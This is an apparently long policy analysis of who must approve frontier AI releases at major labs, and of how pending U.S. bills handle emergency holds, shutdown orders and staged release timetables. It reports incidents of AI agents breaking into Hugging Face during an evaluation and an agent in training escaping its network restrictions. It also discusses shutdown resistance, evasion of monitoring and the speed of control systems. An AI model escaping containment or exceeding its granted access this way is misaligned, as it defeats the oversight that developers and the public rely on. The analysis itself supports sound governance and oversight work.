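He also needs to know what is happening. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Staff had linked suspicious activity to that evaluation on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed security evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. These were research tests, not a release, but a committee depends on staff to tell it about both.

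### OpenAI's 2026 rules

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved", but the framework does not name who approves it. It instead refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which contains the rule against filibusters.

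OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. However, neither framework has a similar rule for unfinished reviews.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one, and rightly says that the newer one mostly leaves out internal use. It also contrasts the older commitment to outside testing with a newer statement that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the older commitment applies only if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants such testing and testers are available. The legal difference is more important, because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer document, the one that names no approver.

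The older framework is also out of date. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the text before any model reached "Critical" capability, its highest danger level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it gave its model Astra that rating for cybersecurity. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not yet updated the text to set out safeguards for such models, although it had promised in August to do so. The chief executive could still sign off on a release, but there was no published standard for judging the model.

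On 18 November, OpenAI described a stricter process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or call off a release. This looks like a hold by default, and it applies to the move to internal use, which most laws do not cover.

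It is unclear who at OpenAI has to act. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. But the group's approval isn't required, so a decision stands if the group doesn't check it. The group does decide whether to publish a safety incident when staff disagree.

OpenAI has set a much clearer default for its machines. Its central Control Room system can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. If the Control Room itself fails, output from frontier models also stops, evidently because the engineers considered what should happen when the overseer is unavailable and chose a hold.

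People can take longer to stop an AI system than software takes to detect a problem. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the training job, according to 日本時事新聞.

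OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It describes a full safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation, as a goal. In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

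### Anthropic's officers, board and trust

Under the versions of Anthropic's scaling policy in force until early 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision about a more dangerous model. They had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust is a group of outsiders without shares in the company who can elect some of its directors. Neither the board nor the trust had to reply, so the two executives could go ahead without a response.

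Version 3 of Anthropic's RSP, introduced in 2026, relies on regular reports about the risks from the company's models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the board and the trust must both approve a report in one case, when Anthropic decides to proceed partly because of marginal risk. This means that the model adds little to the danger from models other companies have already released. Outside approval is most useful for this decision because a company in a race can nearly always argue that its rivals are just as dangerous. If either body fails to act, the report remains unapproved and Anthropic cannot properly rely on that argument.

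Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. An amendment in April let the trust request an outside review of a risk report and gave it the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The two powers have opposite defaults. Anthropic cannot appoint a reviewer without the trustees' approval, but if the trustees do not request a review, they get one only if the policy already requires it.

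Anthropic's announcement of the April changes does not specify a quorum for the trust. This could matter because, for more than a year from April 2024, the trust had only three of its original five members. Christiano, one of the two who had left, now sits on OpenAI's committee.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts the veto points for the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the trust among the most important parts of the policy. He also notes that Anthropic can change the text at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. The same is true of OpenAI's documents, except that OpenAI would need to renegotiate its agreements with the attorneys general before abolishing its committee's powers.

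Approving a report differs from approving a release, because one report can cover several models and a new model can appear between reports. Anthropic separately reviews models before deploying them internally, and a section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes that review.

In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would add an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful). This gives reviewers two weeks in which nobody can hurry them. But the wait ends after 14 days whether or not anyone has approved, so the research can go ahead even if a reviewer has been ill the whole time, unless another rule prevents it. The wait also covers only this one kind of internal use.

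On the same day, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This pause has the opposite default, because it lasts until someone decides that the company's filters against misuse have improved. Anthropic's own researchers may therefore use a model once enough time has passed, but the public may use it only after someone has made a judgement. It is debatable whether public release should have the stricter rule. Customers can do more kinds of harm, but a flawed model that helps to build its successor may introduce mistakes that are hard to find.

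### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's published rule comes closest to holding releases by default. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached a critical capability level may be released externally only after the appropriate governance body has judged the safety case adequate. If that body does not meet, the model cannot be released externally. The rule does not apply to models below that level, and it does not specify which body is appropriate. An earlier version gave three internal councils as examples. If a launch team can choose between councils, it might go to the one that answers fastest.

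Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) gives the release decision to a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. The wording implies that a model without approval stays inside the company. Meta does not say how many leaders must agree or whether anyone records a disagreement.

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, assigns named risks to "risk owners" in its August 2025 framework and sets numerical limits on some test results. It does not identify anyone who must approve a release. A numerical limit cannot be absent or tied, which is an advantage, but somebody still has to run the test and act on the result.

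| Company and rule | Who must approve | What happens if they do not act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or a designated person | The model waits; if only the advisory group is silent, leadership may proceed |
| OpenAI, 2025 agreements | Possibly the board's safety committee | Unknown, because the contract is unpublished |
| OpenAI, November 2026 reviews | Not named | The model appears to stay at its current stage |
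| Anthropic, scaling policy | Board and trust, for risk reports that rely on marginal risk | The report remains unapproved |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Nobody | Research use may begin after 14 days |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | A governance body, for models at a critical level | The model waits |
| Meta, 2025 framework | A leadership team | The model waits, on the natural reading |
| xAI, 2025 framework | Nobody named | Not stated |

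### The test in India

The best-documented case of a skipped approval involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up jointly and which was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used the then-unreleased GPT-4 without the board's approval. *The New York Times* reported this in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied it and later confirmed it.

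OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by chance. In her biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that an employee stopped a director in the corridor after a board meeting and asked whether the board knew about it. Altman had not mentioned it in the meeting. Hagey also describes a meeting at which Altman told directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Much of this comes from people on one side of the dispute that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023, but Microsoft has confirmed the main point about India.

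Nobody had waited for the joint board to decide, so the board had not failed to act. Its approval was formally required, but Microsoft had the model and could switch it on. The test was limited and Microsoft could end it at any time, so the damage was probably small.

A technical lock could prevent a repeat. OpenAI's Control Room already cuts off research models when the system that authorises them is unavailable. A developer could program its servers to refuse any new group of users that has no recorded sign-off. A company that shares its models with a partner would need the lock on the partner's servers too.

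### Whether a power to halt is enough

A committee with the power to halt releases can be as strong as one that must approve them, provided it hears about every launch, gets the evidence and meets in time. If each condition is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are met for only 73% of launches. If the committee stops 80% of the unsafe models it properly considers, a committee that can only halt releases will stop 58% of unsafe models. One that must approve releases will hold back 85%, because the unsafe models it hasn't properly considered also wait. However, 27% of safe models will also be delayed because the committee isn't ready to consider them.

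With a full-time staff and automatic notice of launches, the three figures might rise to 99%. The committees would then stop about 78% and 81% of unsafe models, so the choice between them would hardly matter. The lack of staff for OpenAI's committee is therefore a serious weakness, because a halting power depends on the committee's own effort. Under an approval rule, the company has to bring the evidence to the committee if it wants to launch.

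OpenAI may already treat its committee's approval as required before a launch. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that launches normally wait for the committee. But a company can abandon a custom without telling anyone, and is most likely to do so when a rival has just launched and the committee is slow. Publishing one sentence of the contract would settle whether OpenAI is allowed to launch without the committee's approval.

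Either power also depends on people willing to bring bad news. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the board committee and the advisory group a week after being dismissed from OpenAI's safety staff in the autumn of 2026. They deny leaking to the press and say they worked within the company's norms. They warn that their sudden dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. This is their side of a disputed case, but the fear could be real even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the remaining staff do not know what could get them dismissed.

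### Safety teams and auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the US government that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promise carries out a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

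Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already have several internal teams, so another adds little unless it gets a power the others lack. A team could make more difference at xAI, whose framework names nobody to approve a release. Either way, the standards would have to state whether a company must wait for the team's decision before a launch. Otherwise a company could satisfy the accord by adding another group of advisers whom the chief executive can ignore.

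Auditors are better placed to find out whether people followed the rules. An auditor could compare each release date with its sign-off date and ask to see any written objections. That check would have caught the India test within months, without depending on a chance conversation. It would not have prevented the test, because an audit normally comes after the decision and does not hold up the launch.

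Outside experts who work inside the company could notice problems sooner. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can study how a developer monitors and restricts its own AI agents. It also recommends that this work be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. At OpenAI, that route could lead straight to the board committee, giving it a source of information that does not report to the chief executive.

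OpenAI began a pilot on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Korbak and colleagues had feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but it has not done so. The pilot's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and talks with employees. An assessor who finds something alarming the day before a launch still cannot stop the launch, and has to reach someone able and willing to stop it.

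## Holds that expire and releases in stages

The default can change during a review. A rule can hold a model for six weeks and then allow its release, or let a small preview start without an answer from overseers but require their signature before the developer publishes the weights. Two bills in Congress show how much it matters whether a hold expires.

### Emergency orders that lapse

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but would not require anyone to approve a launch. A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

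The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement and takes effect when the developer receives it. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. If both sides use all the time they have, the dates are as follows:

1. On day 0, the developer receives the provisional order.
2. Day 10 is the developer's last chance to ask for a hearing.
3. By day 40, the secretary must hold the hearing and rule.
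4. On day 45, the provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.
5. On day 135, a final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary has renewed it.

If the secretary does nothing after day 0, the hold ends on day 45, even if the model is as dangerous as before. The secretary cannot then issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

A missed hearing can end the hold even when the secretary wants to keep it. The bill does not allow a final order while a hearing request is unanswered, so if the department has not ruled by day 45, the model goes back into use. Nearly every developer would probably ask for a hearing, because the secretary has to justify the order there.

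Ruling quickly is also risky for the secretary, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the ruling. If the developer asks on day 1 and the secretary rules on day 5, the final order has to be ready by day 12 instead of day 45, which gives a secretary who needs time to write the finding a reason to rule late.

The expiry date protects developers from an official who acts on a hunch and then loses interest. They need that protection because courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales without a judge ever deciding whether to uphold the order.

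The public has less protection if the secretary never acts. The largest developers would have to retain independent verifiers, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. But the bill's section on emergency orders sets no deadline for the secretary to answer a referral, and the model stays in use in the meantime. Congress could require a 14-day pause on any wider release after a referral, although one mistaken verifier could then delay a safe launch.

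These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some improvised holds, but officials could still use other powers if they gave another reason. The Commerce Department cited national security when it restricted Anthropic's models in June, so the bill might not have prevented that order.

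The bill has made little visible progress. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two committees. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up that month and add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026), WilmerHale expected limited floor time after the November elections, with a government funding deadline on 11 December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

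### A shutdown order without an end date

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut down a model. A model would stay in use until the secretary of homeland security determines that a serious incident has occurred and orders the company to act. Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. A company that ignores an order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

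Under this bill, a hold continues if officials don't act. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused and the order stays in force. The order never expires, so even after the problem is fixed, the secretary or a court must lift it.

The difference between the bills is partly justified. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can rest on a prediction, whereas a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have happened already. A model that has just caused ten deaths is much more likely to be unsafe than one an official is worried about, so a lasting hold is easier to defend after an incident. But a developer might repair the fault in a week and then wait months for an answer. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring the secretary to state the conditions for lifting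 an order and to lift it once the developer meets them. The AI Kill Switch Act could include the same clause.

The bill's definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, so the company could argue that the government had no power to order a shutdown. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured when the agents left their controlled environment. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, cites such hacks as a reason to pass the bill this year, so the text should be clear about whether it covers them.

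Neither bill does much about downloadable weights. Lieu said the AI Kill Switch Act would not affect them as written (Rep. Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a change that can require a new public risk report, but not an approval. The secretary could stop a planned publication, but an order issued after publication cannot recall the copies.

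### Extra time, a senior official and a funded clock

By default, neither bill requires anyone to approve a model. A law that does require a review can respond to a missed deadline in several ways short of releasing the model.

One option is the time-limited extension Khan suggests. If an evaluator finishes 60 of 100 model reviews on time and another 30 in an extra month, the final default applies to only 10 models instead of 40.

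An extension helps an evaluator that has nearly finished its tests, but not one that lacks the staff to run them. Extensions favour the public over the developer, but the developer knows the new date. The main danger is that an evaluator who always gets the extra month will start to plan on it. A law could allow one extension per model and require the evaluator to publish which tests remain and when it expects to finish them.

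Another response is to pass the decision to a named senior official. This helps only if the official can still act when the evaluator cannot. An event such as a government shutdown could stop both.

A senior official also tends to know less about the model than the evaluator does, and to hear more from people who care about the launch. A developer who expects a friendlier decision from the official has a reason to slow down the evaluator. Requiring the official to publish the evaluator's draft findings alongside the decision would make those findings harder to ignore.

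A funded clock starts the review period only when the evaluator has a complete file and enough staff to test the model, which addresses the cause of many missed deadlines. Khan argues that either funding should match the duty to evaluate or Congress should choose a default other than release. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the federal testing centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, so the clock should depend on the staff the centre actually has.

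Opponents of AI could keep the clock from starting by cutting the evaluator's budget, although developers' fees could keep a basic team in place. The requirement for a complete file can also be abused, because an evaluator can always ask for one more document, as the long pauses in chemical reviews suggest. A law could give the evaluator ten days to list everything missing and treat the file as complete if no list arrives. This is a fairly safe use of deemed approval, because a missed deadline would only start the review, without releasing anything.

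### A timetable from preview to weights

The developer can share the model with some people while overseers work. A preview brings in some income and shows the evaluator how real users behave. OpenAI's blueprint, which Khan reproduces, would let companies share a model with outside testers before or during the federal review. The FRONTIER Act also does not count giving outsiders a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

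Merrell used a similar exception to give thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors. A preview therefore needs a limit on the number of users and a list of them that the overseer can check.

In the following invented timetable, the evaluator confirms on 1 March that it has a complete file and the staff to review it.

| Deadline | Decision due | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Evaluator, on a preview for up to 50 named organisations | The preview opens if the company's safety officer has signed |
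| 30 April | Evaluator, on general access | One 30-day extension begins; the preview continues at the same size |
| 30 May | Evaluator, at the end of the extension | The decision passes to a named senior official |
| 13 June | Senior official | The decision passes to an outside evaluator approved in advance |
| 13 July | Outside evaluator | General access waits, and the developer may ask a court to order a decision |
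| 27 October, if general access began on 30 April | Evaluator, on publishing the weights | The weights stay private, and the developer may ask a court to order a decision |

The developer can apply to publish the weights only after 90 days of general access, and the evaluator then has another 90 days to decide. The court can make the evaluator decide but cannot itself approve the model, because a judge is no better placed than the developer to know whether the model is safe.

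The defaults become stricter because mistakes become harder to correct. Suppose an unsafe model would do $5 billion of harm in the preview, a recall would avoid 90% of it, and delaying a safe preview costs $50 million. By the earlier comparison of costs, holding is better only if the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds 9.1%. If the harm under general access is $50 billion, a recall avoids 70% of it, and delay costs $200 million, the threshold falls to 1.3%.

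Once the weights are released, a recall can't prevent any of the harm. Delaying their release might cost only $100 million, because customers can already use the model through the developer's servers, and the threshold is then 0.2%. A model with a 5% chance of being unsafe should therefore enter the preview even if the overseers don't answer, but it should go no further until they do.

A clean record at one stage is limited evidence about the next. Fifty carefully chosen companies will not try what criminals would try with general access, and months of use behind the developer's filters are little evidence of how a model will be used once anyone can remove them. Before approving release of the weights, the evaluator would have to test a version with its safeguards removed. A serious incident at any stage should also change the default to a hold until someone signs off. That depends on companies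 reporting incidents promptly, but the AI Kill Switch Act would give them 15 days, which is as long as the whole review for the preview.

Developers will object that almost eight months is too long to wait to publish weights. Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are catching up quickly, according to Lieu's office, and holding back one model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already public. That is a good reason for the evaluator to approve sooner, but it doesn't justify releasing the weights automatically, because somebody has to check that the two models are equally dangerous.

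### Risk before the first release

The timetable starts when the developer asks to release the model, and by then company staff may have been using the model for months. The timetable would not have affected the attack on Hugging Face.

The FRONTIER Act does better here because the secretary could restrict development and internal use as well as deployment. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, although the secretary would still rely on the developers to notice them. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to technology that a company makes available to others, so a model that only employees can use appears to fall outside it.

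An earlier stage could fill the gap by requiring a named person inside the company to sign off before a model may change the company's code, start training runs or reach the internet. The default would be a hold, even though this stage has the fewest users, because the company may not be able to remove the model's influence from the systems it has worked on. The hold should also cause less delay than one that depends on the government, since the company can find a deputy for an absent reviewer the same day.

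Internal systems change constantly, so permission to use them could expire after 60 days or after a major change. If nobody acts, the permission would lapse and staff would go back to the last approved version, which keeps most work going. The AI Kill Switch Act lists a similar return to an earlier version among the measures the government should consider. The signer may start renewing out of habit, particularly if every renewal comes with the same thick file.

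### Renewals that turn a hold into a ban

The timetable allows one extension, but the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary renew a final order any number of times. If every order runs its full term, three renewals bring the hold to 405 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, so the order expires if the secretary doesn't act, but a secretary who keeps renewing it could keep a model off the market for years.

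Emergency powers over electricity suggest this worry is realistic. The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order power plants to run in an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, one order during a Texas heat wave in 2023 lasted four hours on each of two days, while the department has extended others to more than a year. In May 2025, just before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open for 90 days, and by November it had renewed the order twice. Requiring a new finding every 90 days is a weak restraint if the same officials make it each time. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that orders overriding planned closures differ significantly from past practice and rest on "shaky legal ground".

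The FRONTIER Act adds some outside checks. The secretary must publish each final order and renewal and send Congress a copy within three days, and the developer can challenge them in court. But a court could overturn an order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary, and Congress would not have to act. An older energy law has a similar weakness. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, it limits the President's emergency orders for power plants to 90 days and requires any extension to go to Congress. That requirement restrains the President only if Congress responds.

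A firmer limit would require a court or an outside panel to approve any renewal after the second, as one option in Anthropic's framework does for temporary restrictions. The order would lapse if the court or panel did not act in time, which brings back the danger that an unsafe model is released because a court is slow. The harm would be smaller if a lapse only returned the model to the stage it had reached before the order. Customers would get their access back, but the developer still could not publish the weights for the first time without approval.
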